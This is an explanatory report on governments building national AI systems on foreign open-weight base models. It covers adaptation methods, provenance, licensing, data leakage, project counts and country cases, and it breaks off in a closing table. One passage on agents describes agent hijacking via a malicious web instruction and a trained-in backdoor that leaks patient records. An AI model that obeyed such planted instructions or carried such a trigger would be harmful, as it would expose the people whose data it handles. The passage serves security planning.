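# Building National AI Systems on Foreign Open-Weight Models: Dependence, Security and the Origin of Base Models

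## What open-weight models are and what a derived model takes from its base

A national AI system, also commonly called "sovereign AI", is a model or service that a government backs to serve national needs, such as an assistant that works in the country's own languages or one that ministries can run on their own machines. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, most national projects that disclose their starting point took a model that a foreign developer had trained and published, then trained it further. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that most countries care less about making every part of a model themselves than about being able to run, change and govern it at home without depending on a foreign firm's servers or licence terms. Whether an adapted foreign model gives them this control depends on what the adaptation replaces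 and what it leaves in place.

### From download to deployment

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection. The plan of the layers is called the architecture. A separate component, the tokenizer, cuts text into short pieces called tokens. To write an answer, a program runs the question's tokens through the layers to get a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

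The weights begin as random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an immense amount of text and adjusts the weights θ, step by step, to make this sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Predicting well across so much text requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, all of which end up in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, estimates that this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The time and hardware required are the main reason to start from a model that someone else has trained.

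Now take an imaginary country with a language in its own script and a national laboratory that owns a few dozen of these chips. The health ministry wants an assistant for rural clinics. The laboratory goes to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained weights other people can copy and run. This becomes its base model. (Engineers also use "base model" more narrowly, for the raw product of pretraining before anyone has taught it to hold a conversation. Developers often publish both the raw version and a finished one, and the laboratory could start from either.)

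*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, adapted two Nemotron 3 models from the American chip company Nvidia to Southeast Asian languages. The first step was continued pretraining, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but its parameters θ start from the downloaded values and the training text leans towards the local languages. For the smaller model, AI Singapore used 150 billion tokens. Much of this was questions and answers, worked reasoning, code, and sentences paired with their English translations, where other developers might rely on ordinary web text. The run took 114 hours on 32 chips. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that three other notable model families for the region, SEA-LION v3.5, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, were also made by continued pretraining of open-weight models.

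A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to answer them in post-training, by showing it example dialogues or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This also sets the model's tone, how it follows instructions and what it refuses. For the clinic assistant, the laboratory would supply nurses' questions with sound answers, and cases where the right answer is to send the patient to hospital.

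AI Singapore combined example dialogues with distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its version the student writes an answer, and the teacher, a much larger Nemotron with 550 billion weights, supplies its own probabilities at each position in that answer. Training then shrinks the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_x p_{\text{student}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}$$

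which is large when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives little probability. This took twelve hours for the smaller model. Finally AI Singapore merged each result with an Nvidia model of the same size, combining the two sets of weights into one. So Nvidia's work entered a Singaporean model by three routes: the starting weights, the teacher and the merge.

To deploy the imaginary laboratory's derived model, the ministry loads the weights onto its own servers and adds a filter for harmful content, a searchable store of national treatment guidelines and an app for the nurses. The model is one component of that system. A government can own and control everything around the weights while most of what they contain still comes from abroad.

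### What stays and what the local developer can change

Every weight in the derived model starts with its value from the foreign base model. Further training usually changes weights throughout the network, though *OpenSeal* reports that the developers of SeaLLM 3 updated only a small subset that they had linked to particular languages. Either way, the laboratory is adjusting a model that someone else made, and it cannot find and delete the part that determines how the base responds to questions about, for example, a border dispute.

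The architecture stays too, since the weights only fit the network that produced them. The tokenizer also carries over, and it causes more trouble. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the languages they prioritize, and text in other scripts breaks into many small fragments. AI Singapore found that Nemotron's tokenizer split Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as AI Singapore's earlier tokenizer did. If the same happens with the imaginary country's language, the assistant can hold about a fifth as much of a patient's history at once, and each answer takes about five times as many steps to write. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that more local text does not fully make up for this. The laboratory could extend or replace the tokenizer, but it would then have to change the weights that read tokens in and write them out, which AI Singapore left for later work.

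Knowledge is easier to add. The clinic assistant keeps what the base learned about medicine, English and computer code, and continued pretraining adds local language and facts. This training can also cause the model to lose old abilities, which is why AI Singapore mixed English reasoning and code into its regional text. The gains can be large even with a tokenizer poorly suited to the language. On a set of regional tests, the bigger model's Tamil score rose from 21.83 to 56.35.

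Which requests a derived model refuses depends on the model the laboratory started from. A finished model keeps its maker's refusals. A raw model has had less of that training, though it can still pick up refusals from a teacher model or a merge with another model. The laboratory may want to remove some refusals and keep others. The Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB, in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), cites the refusal of the Chinese company's products to give information about the events in Tiananmen Square. A health ministry would want to remove that refusal but keep a refusal to help with poisoning. Training does not reliably change one kind of refusal without affecting the other. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to evidence that even well-meaning developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training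 it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

### Open weights, open source and hosted services

The laboratory usually cannot look at the text its base model was trained on. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, and often the training code, so nobody outside the original developer can rebuild the model or check what went into it. This is the difference between an open-weight model and a fully open-source one. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, it has asked since 2024 that an open-source AI come with its weights, the code for training and for preparing the data, and the data itself, or enough detail to reproduce the data where its owners cannot share it.

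Official vocabulary has begun to follow. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved four labels:

| Label | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, and all training data |
| Open Source AI | The same, except that a detailed description may stand in for data that law or technology makes impossible to share |
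| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence |
| Weights Available AI | The same, under a licence that restricts use, for example by purpose or country |

Researchers tend to use "open-weight" for the last two together. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely developers adopt such models, counts any weights available on Hugging Face, whatever the licence. That broader sense suits the national laboratory because it can download the file in both cases, although the licence still governs what it can do with the file afterwards. The laboratory's base model will probably come without its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face, found that in 2025 models with only their weights open overtook truly open-source ones for the first time.

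In a hosted service, the supplier keeps the model on its own servers, and customers reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface that connects it to their own software. The supplier can change the model overnight or cut a customer off, but it cannot do either to a copy already stored in a ministry's data centre. Many companies, including DeepSeek, offer both a hosted service and downloadable weights, so a government that bans or approves "DeepSeek" has to specify which it means.

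### Where the data goes

A file of weights cannot send data anywhere by itself. When the ministry runs the model on its own server, a nurse's question stays in the building unless some other program sends it out. With a hosted service, the question goes to whoever runs the server, who may not be the model's maker. If a domestic cloud company hosts foreign weights, for example, the domestic company receives the data.

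In July 2025, NÚKIB rated the threat from DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface as high, on the grounds that they send what users enter to servers in China, where the authorities can access it. The agency was also concerned that other companies' products may pass data to DeepSeek through the interface without their users being able to tell. A "national" assistant that merely forwards questions to a foreign interface works the same way. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's published models, however, when an organisation runs them locally and they cannot communicate with the company's servers.

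That last condition has a practical purpose. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team of Masaryk University in Brno, cautions that even a local model can send web requests and leak data unless the operator restricts its outside communication. The software that runs the model, rather than the weights themselves, makes these requests, and it can open a network connection like any other program. Some file formats can also carry executable code alongside the weights. The usual precautions are to inspect the code, choose a format that stores only weights, and block outgoing traffic.

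Data is harder to protect when the model runs as an agent, meaning that software has connected it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. The model still only produces text, but the software treats some of that text as commands and carries them out. Suppose the ministry lets its assistant reorder medicines online while it has patients' records open. The model's own behaviour then affects where the data goes. A malicious instruction on a supplier's web page might get the agent to paste a record into a form, an attack known as agent hijacking. A backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model and that appears only on a particular trigger, could in principle do the same. Neither requires a server belonging to the model's maker. An agent could therefore satisfy the wording of the Czech exemption, with DeepSeek's addresses blocked, and still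 leak data to other addresses on the internet. Cutting off the whole network would prevent this but would also stop the agent from ordering medicines, so the ministry has to decide which addresses the agent may reach and what it may send there.

### Maker, ancestry and custody

It is therefore useful to know a model's provenance, the record of where it came from. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *provenance* as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. For AI models, it helps to split this record into three parts. The maker is the organisation that produced the model, and it matters because it is subject to some country's laws. The ancestry is the set of earlier models and data behind the weights, from which the model may have inherited its behaviour. Custody covers everyone who has held the files, any of whom could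 have altered them.

The three can point to different countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, investigating a break-in in July 2026, used a model that the article calls Nvidia's, a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had trained. An American firm made and published that file, but its ancestry is Chinese. Conversely, many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

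In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published an official template for such records, a voluntary list of the minimum that an AI system's "bill of materials", or list of ingredients, should contain. The producer field can hold several names, since one company may have pretrained the model and another fine-tuned it. Other fields record the model's predecessors, including any used for distillation, and the origin of each dataset. The list also includes a hash of the weights file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the laboratory received exactly what the publisher released, but it does not show that the publisher told the truth about the model's ancestry.

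Even a candid developer can leave a model's origin unclear. *SEA-LION-v4.8* names its teacher and its merge partners, which is more than many projects do, and the teacher's file name shows that AI Singapore used a copy published by the software company Red Hat. But the paper gives two different starting points for the larger model. A table lists Nvidia's base version, while the text gives a file name without the word "Base", the form Nvidia uses for its finished models. Readers therefore can't tell from these details whether the model began with Nvidia's refusals already in place.

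### Four positions

Governments and their advisers disagree about whether a country should build on a foreign model, and on which one. One camp would use the best foreign base available. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers open foreign models significantly better for middle powers than closed ones, though it grants that they may still create dependence. A second camp would exclude models from rival states. NÚKIB argues, about DeepSeek's hosted products, that a country's legal environment can be reason enough to distrust what its companies make, and this camp extends the argument to downloaded weights. A third would test every model, whatever its origin. Brookings leans this way, opposing a ban on Chinese open-weight models and stressing that anyone can examine open ones. A fourth would train a model at home from scratch, starting from random weights, and CNAS counted 21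 such projects in June 2026. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about questions that evidence can address: how much capability a foreign base supplies, whether its political slant and security weaknesses survive local training, whether a backdoor could also survive and escape detection, whether anyone can establish a model's true origin, what leverage a supplier keeps after publishing a model, and how far a known origin changes what officials decide and what the public will trust.

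## Which countries build on whose models

The fullest public record of national AI projects is an index that CNAS began publishing in April 2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index held 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union by June. About 63 of them involve building or adapting a model, and CNAS found a disclosed base model for only 25 of those. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25, and France's Mistral and Google's Gemma are tied for second. About three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models rarely appeared before 2025 but are now used in six countries. Five of these (Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates) use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan uses a model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI.

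### What CNAS counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks government-backed AI projects in countries other than the United States and China. Its methodology memo sets three tests for including a project. The government must back it with both a document, such as a contract or published strategy, and a real contribution, such as money or computing time. The project must aim to build domestic AI capacity for security, the economy or national culture. It must also receive at least $250,000 of public money for a model or dataset, or $2 million for infrastructure. CNAS deliberately set these minimums low so that it would not mistake a poor country's small budget for a lack of interest. Where a government does not disclose the budget, the researchers judge the project's scale by its hardware, the size of the model or the number of people it reaches.

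CNAS counts any kind of further training as a model project. A modest fine-tune of Llama is one entry, and so is South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. CNAS excludes contracts that mainly buy access to a commercial AI service, even if the supplier has fine-tuned it for the customer. The index lists what governments are trying to build, which may differ a good deal from what their officials use.

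### Why the percentages differ

Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three authors, broke down the January 2026 data in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published in the newsletter consensusdrift. He gives more detail than the June edition does but counts some things differently.

| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 139 | 184 |
| Model projects | 50 | about 63 |
| Model projects with a disclosed base | 23 | 25 |
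| Llama | 14 of 36 base-model entries | 14 of 25 projects |
| From-scratch projects | 17, plus 4 that also use an existing base | 21, or "about 40 percent" |

The 36 entries come from 23 projects because several projects use more than one base. Llama accounts for 14 entries (39 percent), followed by Mistral's models with seven, Gemma with six, Qwen with five and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper with three. In June CNAS calculated the share by project instead of by entry, which puts Llama at 56 percent. Llama's share of all 63 model projects is 22 percent, so the claim that most sovereign models are built on Llama holds only for projects that disclose a base.

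Llama's count also stood at 14 on both dates, though the index gained about 13 model projects in between. The comparison is rough because one project can have more than one entry (Mistral's seven entries came from six projects). Still, there is no sign that use of Llama grew during those six months, when Meta was holding back its newest model.

The two June figures for from-scratch models do not match, since 21 out of 63 is 33 percent, and CNAS does not explain the gap. The 21 may be projects that only train from scratch, while the percentage may also include the four that do both. That would make 25 out of 63, or 40 percent. But the same calculation for January gives 42 percent, and CNAS describes the June share as a new high, so this explanation may be wrong. The June share seems to be between a third and two-fifths.

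The number of projects with no known starting point stands out more. If 25 disclose a base and 21 trained from scratch, then between 17 and 21 of the 63 did neither, depending on how far the two groups overlap. In January the figure was ten out of 50. This group is larger than the group built on Llama, and it may not have the same mix of American, French and Chinese bases as the projects that disclose theirs. A developer who expects criticism for using a Chinese model has a reason not to disclose it.

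### Singapore: did SEA-LION drop Meta?

In November 2025 TechNode reported that Singapore's national programme had switched SEA-LION from Meta's models to Qwen. SEA-LION's release history is more complicated than a defection from an American supplier to a Chinese one, which is how other outlets described the move.

| SEA-LION version | Starting model | Maker's country |
|---|---|---|
| v1, 2023 | None (trained from scratch) | Singapore |
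| v2, 2024 | Llama 3 | United States |
| v3 | Llama and Gemma 2, in separate versions | United States |
| v4, late 2025 | Gemma 3 | United States |
| v4, November 2025 | Qwen3 | China |
| v4, by February 2026 | Apertus | Switzerland |
| v4.5, May 2026 | Qwen3.6 | China |
| v4.8, 2026 | Nemotron 3 | United States |

AI Singapore was already using Google's models alongside Meta's before it began using Qwen. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the supplier's own account, says the team chose the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the foundation for the fourth generation. AI Singapore then added the Qwen version, and its *SEA-LION v4* collection on Hugging Face offers both, along with one built on the Swiss model Apertus. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* still lists Llama among four current foundations and quotes the team on its "multi-architectural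 strategy". TechNode was right that AI Singapore had started using Qwen, and none of the later versions in the table starts from Llama. But AI Singapore kept releasing models on several bases instead of switching from one supplier to another, and its v4.8 models start from an American one again.

The suppliers also helped develop the models. According to TechNode, Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the first Qwen version, which was further trained on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, while AI Singapore contributed regional datasets and ran the evaluation. Google supplied training infrastructure and scientific help for the Gemma version. Having several base models gives Singapore alternatives if one supplier changes course, but each version still depends on the company that supplied its base. According to the model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the starting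 weights, the tokenizer and the teacher model, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, all come from Alibaba. AI Singapore's own training consisted entirely of distillation and merging. The card also warns that the model has not been aligned for safety and leaves that work to whoever deploys it.

A chart of base models over time drawn from the CNAS index can show a supplier arriving well before it did, because CNAS dates a project by its announcement but lists every base it has used. Chavez writes that Qwen appeared in one project before 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION, which launched at the end of 2023, but the Qwen version of SEA-LION came out almost two years later. Chavez's other finding on timing is more reliable because it concerns new projects. One Qwen-based project joined the index in each quarter of 2025, two of them in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

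### The Emirates, Kazakhstan and Taiwan

The Emirati project was K2 Think, a reasoning model that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 released in September 2025. According to its technical report, the developers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They served the model on chips from the American company Cerebras. consensusdrift points out that the release came only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a giant data-centre project with American partners. The Emirates evidently saw no contradiction in combining American hardware with Chinese weights. In January 2026 the university released K2 Think V2 on a base that it had trained itself, so the K2 Think name now covers both a model built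 on Qwen and one built on an Emirati base.

CNAS reports that 01.AI gave direct technical support for Kazakhstan's AlemLLM and that the base was reportedly a proprietary Chinese model. If that is correct, Kazakhstan needed the supplier's cooperation to get the weights, unlike the imaginary health ministry, which downloaded a published file, and outsiders cannot compare AlemLLM with its base because they do not have it. This may be the closest tie between a national model and a Chinese laboratory in the index, but it is also among the least documented.

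01.AI had itself borrowed the architecture of its earlier Yi models from Meta's Llama, as it acknowledges in its documentation. It trained its own weights, so these models are less closely tied to Llama than if 01.AI had used Llama as a base model.

Taiwan, by contrast, built on American models. Its National Science and Technology Council sponsored TAIDE, short for Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, to create a model that writes in traditional characters and suits the island's language and circumstances. The team released the first public version, based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, in April 2024, and a version based on Llama 3 within weeks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, so the developers had to add Chinese vocabulary to its tokenizer before training it further. They took on this extra work even though Qwen was already available and had been trained on far more Chinese, which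 is evidence against the idea that countries simply pick whichever base model handles their language best.

### Chains of dependence

National projects also build on one another. Chavez lists Indonesia's Sahabat-AI among the Llama-based projects, but Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes it as built on SEA-LION. Both can be true because SEA-LION v3 came in Llama and Gemma versions. Indonesia would then depend on a Singaporean model built on an American one, and a weakness could enter at either stage. The chain is shorter when Singapore builds on Switzerland's Apertus, which has no American or Chinese base. More projects are likely to build on one another, because 43 of the 50 model projects in the January data had released their weights or promised to.

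Chinese developers have depended on American models too. Stanford HAI found that many Chinese laboratories started out on Llama, and some of the country's military researchers did as well. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a Chinese paper by researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to make ChatBIT, a system for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Meta replied that its licence forbade military use. Reuters established that researchers had built the system, but not that any military unit relied on it.

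More recent work draws on American models whose weights are not public. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found military researchers training domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. This technique, called distillation, makes the origin harder to see than in ChatBIT's case. A Chinese system trained this way can get part of its ability from an American model even if its base model is entirely Chinese, so a count of base models would miss the dependence.

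### Ukraine and other military users

Ukraine is the best-documented case of a country at war choosing a foreign base model. In December 2025 its digital ministry and Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator, announced a national model built on Google's Gemma. StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google's Gemma Framework* describes the model as meant for both military and civilian use. Kyivstar is funding and leading the work and will hand the finished model to the state, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*.

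The ministry had compared Gemma with other open models, including Mistral's and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Misha Nestor of Kyivstar said in Intelligent CIO Europe that Gemma was chosen because it supports more than 140 languages, including Ukrainian, accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once and handles more than text. According to the magazine, the choice was also political, because picking Google would strengthen Ukraine's economic and technological ties abroad.

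In *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026), Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, says that "there are no restrictions" if the vendor lets Ukraine run the model on its own servers, and that a model's country of origin is not the deciding factor. He said that a recent American order to Anthropic to cut off access to powerful models had confirmed the need for Ukraine to run models itself. Ukraine does not yet follow this policy everywhere. The assistant in Diia, the government services app, still sends its queries to Gemini, which Google hosts and provides free of charge. The ministry removes personal data first and regards the arrangement as "interim".

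The project's history casts doubt on Kyslyi's further claim that the model is "essentially a commodity". *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian business outlet Економічна правда, recounts that the planners never intended to train from scratch and expected a first version by December 2025. By June 2026 the team was still finishing a trial model of four billion parameters. That month Shumko (2026), in *Український ШІ «Сяйво» знову відкладають*, reported that the full-sized model would move to the newer Gemma 4 and that the team would have to adapt its Ukrainian tokenizer a second time. If moving to a new generation from the same supplier means repeating work, switching to Mistral would probably take at least as much work.

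It isn't clear that the move has happened. In August, InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026), based on an interview with the head of the ministry, still named Gemma 3 as the base model. It said a test version was due by the end of 2026 and public access in January 2027. Much of the delay came from problems that had little to do with Google. InternetUA reported that the developers struggled to hire specialists and clear copyright, and that in November they were recruiting volunteers to correct scanned archive pages for the training data.

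The project relies on Google for Gemma and for the computers the team is using for the initial training. Total Telecom reports that Kyivstar and the ministry have promised to keep sensitive national data in Ukraine. The team should stop relying on Google's computers once the weights are on Ukrainian servers, which is the purpose of Kyslyi's rule, but it will need them again for any further large training run that it lacks the machines to do itself.

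Ukraine also has a smaller alternative in the Ukrainian-language MamayLM models, which INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, published in coordination with both governments. They have 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip, and are also based on Gemma 3.

The French army, which has a strong supplier at home, planned to test its own battlefield command system, Arcadia, at a NATO exercise in June 2026. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reports that the army developed Arcadia with Mistral, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI as an answer to Maven, the system that NATO bought from the American company Palantir. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, said that NATO's use of Maven raised questions of digital sovereignty. The army also has its own language model for staff officers, Berthier.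 Singapore likewise calls SEA-LION its own model, but that description does not establish which weights a model started from.

Ukraine and France both want AI systems that no foreign company can switch off. Ukraine accepts foreign weights to achieve this, while France can use models from Mistral, a French company. Two cases are not enough to show how armed forces in general choose models, and most have good reason not to disclose which ones they use.

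### What a count of national projects misses

Some of the gaps follow from CNAS's rules for what to include. Diia's assistant runs on a purchased service, so by itself it would be excluded as commercial access, however many Ukrainians use it. A ministry can also use a company's product built on a foreign model without that product meeting the requirement of government backing. CNAS also warns that its researchers may miss projects with no documentation in English or a language they can readily translate, and that some announced projects will never appear.

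Other uses are too small or too ordinary to look like sovereign AI. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* describes how the ministry automated part of its licensing work. Qwen extracts the text from scanned documents, then a Gemma model checks each application and recommends whether to issue the licence. The system probably falls outside the index because it applies existing models and does not aim to build national capacity. CNAS does not list Ukraine among the countries with a Chinese base, which is correct for the national model but leaves out the ministry's use of Qwen, a Chinese model.

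## The case for building on a foreign base model

Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch and has started every version since 2024 from foreign weights. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development, described SEA-LION as grounded in its region rather than competing at the top of global rankings. A foreign base suits that aim because the country takes grammar, code and general knowledge from whoever publishes them, and spends its own money on text in local languages and on tests written by people who speak them. Leslie Teo, who runs AI products at AI Singapore, said the aim was AI that is "open, affordable, and locally relevant".

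### The arithmetic of a head start

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a model with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

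Teo's remark comes from Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), which also gives the training figures for both models. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The Singaporean version started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B and was trained on just over 100 billion more tokens, in Southeast Asian languages.

| | Training Qwen3-32B | Further training for Singapore |
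|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 36 trillion | 100 billion |
| Operations | about 7 × 10²⁴ | about 2 × 10²² |
| Time on 32 chips | about 17 years | about 17 days |
| Chip rental | about $10 million | about $27,000 |

The last two rows are rough estimates for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is reasonable for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. The 360-to-1 ratio between the columns does not depend on either assumption. The imaginary national laboratory, with its few dozen chips, could do the smaller job but not the larger one.

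But the formula covers only a single successful run. It leaves out failed runs, preliminary small experiments, data collection and cleaning, post-training, evaluation and salaries. Tan put Singapore's national programme at S$70 million (about US$54 million), which covers SEA-LION, a second model called MERaLiON and the development of local talent. On the assumptions above, chips for one full pretraining run would cost less than a fifth of that, and chips for the further training about a two-thousandth. Nearly all the money must therefore go on things the formula leaves out. A developer needs many of these whichever route it takes, so 360 to 1 is not the ratio of what two national projects would cost.

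Building on a foreign base model also removes the risk of paying to train a base model from scratch and then finding that it performs poorly. A laboratory can download five candidates, test them in its own language and reject four before it spends anything on training.

Developers working in smaller languages have a further reason to build on a foreign model, because they have too little text in those languages to train a model on it alone. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on Singapore's 100 billion regional tokens would have about three training tokens per parameter, while Qwen3-32B had more than a thousand. A developer starting from scratch would have to fill the gap with English and other foreign text, as Alibaba has already done across 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud reports that AI Singapore's model, built on Qwen3-32B, ranked first among open models under 200 billion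 parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of Southeast Asian language tests. However, Alibaba supplied the base model, and AI Singapore maintains the tests. The ranking also doesn't show how much of the performance came from Qwen and how much from the local training.

The finished model is small enough to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. This must be the version that AI Singapore compressed to four bits per weight, which takes up about 16 gigabytes, since the eight-bit version would use all the laptop's memory. For a rural clinic with a poor internet connection, being able to run the model on a laptop may matter more than the ranking.

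### What happened to Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model.

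Allied governments had no special protection. The German broadcaster DW reported that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". Oliver Grün, president of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called the decision a wake-up call. He said Europe's dependence on technology it did not control was a bigger problem than the possibility that a government might restrict such technology.

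Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that access would start to return on 1 July, less than three weeks after it was cut off. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a ministry that used Fable 5 could have switched to an older one the same evening. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how much damage a cut-off does, but strong evidence that allies can lose access without warning over a dispute in which they have no part.

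An order of this kind cannot stop the ministry from running a downloaded model on its own machines, because the copy needs nothing from its maker to keep working. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that nobody can recall weights after release, because copies spread to other sites and private machines. The think tank is concerned about misuse, but the same fact guarantees that a national developer can keep using its copy.

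Moving a supplier's servers to friendly territory protects a country less than it seems to. *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports one such proposal. European data centres alone would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order bound an American company and restricted access by the user's nationality. The United Arab Emirates has a similar problem with its cloud. Under a 2024 partnership with Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi group G42 owns the buildings and machines, but Microsoft has operational control. The reverse arrangement is also fragile. If a ministry downloads Qwen and runs it on a rented American cloud, nobody can recall its copy of the model, but the machines can still be switched off. This arrangement is probably common, since Chatham House observes that most countries' cloud computing remains almost entirely dependent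 on American providers.

### What companies do

Large European companies were using models from several countries before June. *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, a Reuters article, reports that executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens, for instance, runs DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron alongside others. The Fable 5 order came too late to cause these choices, though it gave the companies a better argument for them.

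Orange, the French telecoms group, compared running a Chinese model on its own infrastructure to buying a painting in China and taking it home, because no data goes back (商傳媒, *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險*, 2026, a Taiwanese article drawing on the same interviews). The comparison works for possession and for data, provided the operator takes the network precautions that any local model needs. It works less well for content, because a model, unlike a painting, can write code or advise nurses. By November Orange was selling businesses a French-hosted "Protected Mode" that used OpenAI and Qwen models but not Anthropic's (Constantin, *Orange’s Protected Mode runs OpenAI and Qwen models, not Anthropic’s*, 2026).

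The executives also complained about price. Hosted services charge by the token, and software agents use many tokens because they repeatedly read documents and call tools. Orange said its managers would be obsessed with the cost per token until the end of the year, and cited Uber, which had used up its 2026 token budget in four months. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model pays for chips and electricity instead, however many questions it handles, which is cheaper if the machines stay busy. A ministry whose assistant answers a few hundred questions a day would probably pay less for a hosted service, and would have to justify its own hardware on grounds of control.

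### One dependency for another

The Centre for Future Generations states the main objection: "uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models simply substitutes one dependency for another." The same could be said of Gemma or Llama. A country that builds on any of these models relies on a foreign company for the next version, for knowledge of how the model was made and for whatever the model learned from its training data.

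Those who favour foreign bases mostly accept this. Chatham House prefers foreign open models to foreign closed ones partly because published weights and training details let countries learn from one another, and it considers a national model without any outside help unlikely for a middle power. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, go further. They argue that almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI, because the supply of minerals, chips, energy, networks, data and talent runs through a few bottlenecks scattered across the world. A country that trained its own model would still have foreign chips under it. They recommend "managed interdependence": list the dependencies layer by layer, act on the ones that can be changed, use several suppliers, and write into contracts and technical standards that systems must be portable from one to another. (Their publisher,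 Brookings, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors. All four gain when governments give up on self-sufficiency, although Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.)

On this view the useful question is what the developer loses, and how fast, if the relationship ends.

| If this happens | Foreign hosted service | Foreign weights on the country's own machines |
|---|---|---|
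| The supplier's government orders a cut-off | The service can stop the same day | The copy keeps running, but new versions may not come |
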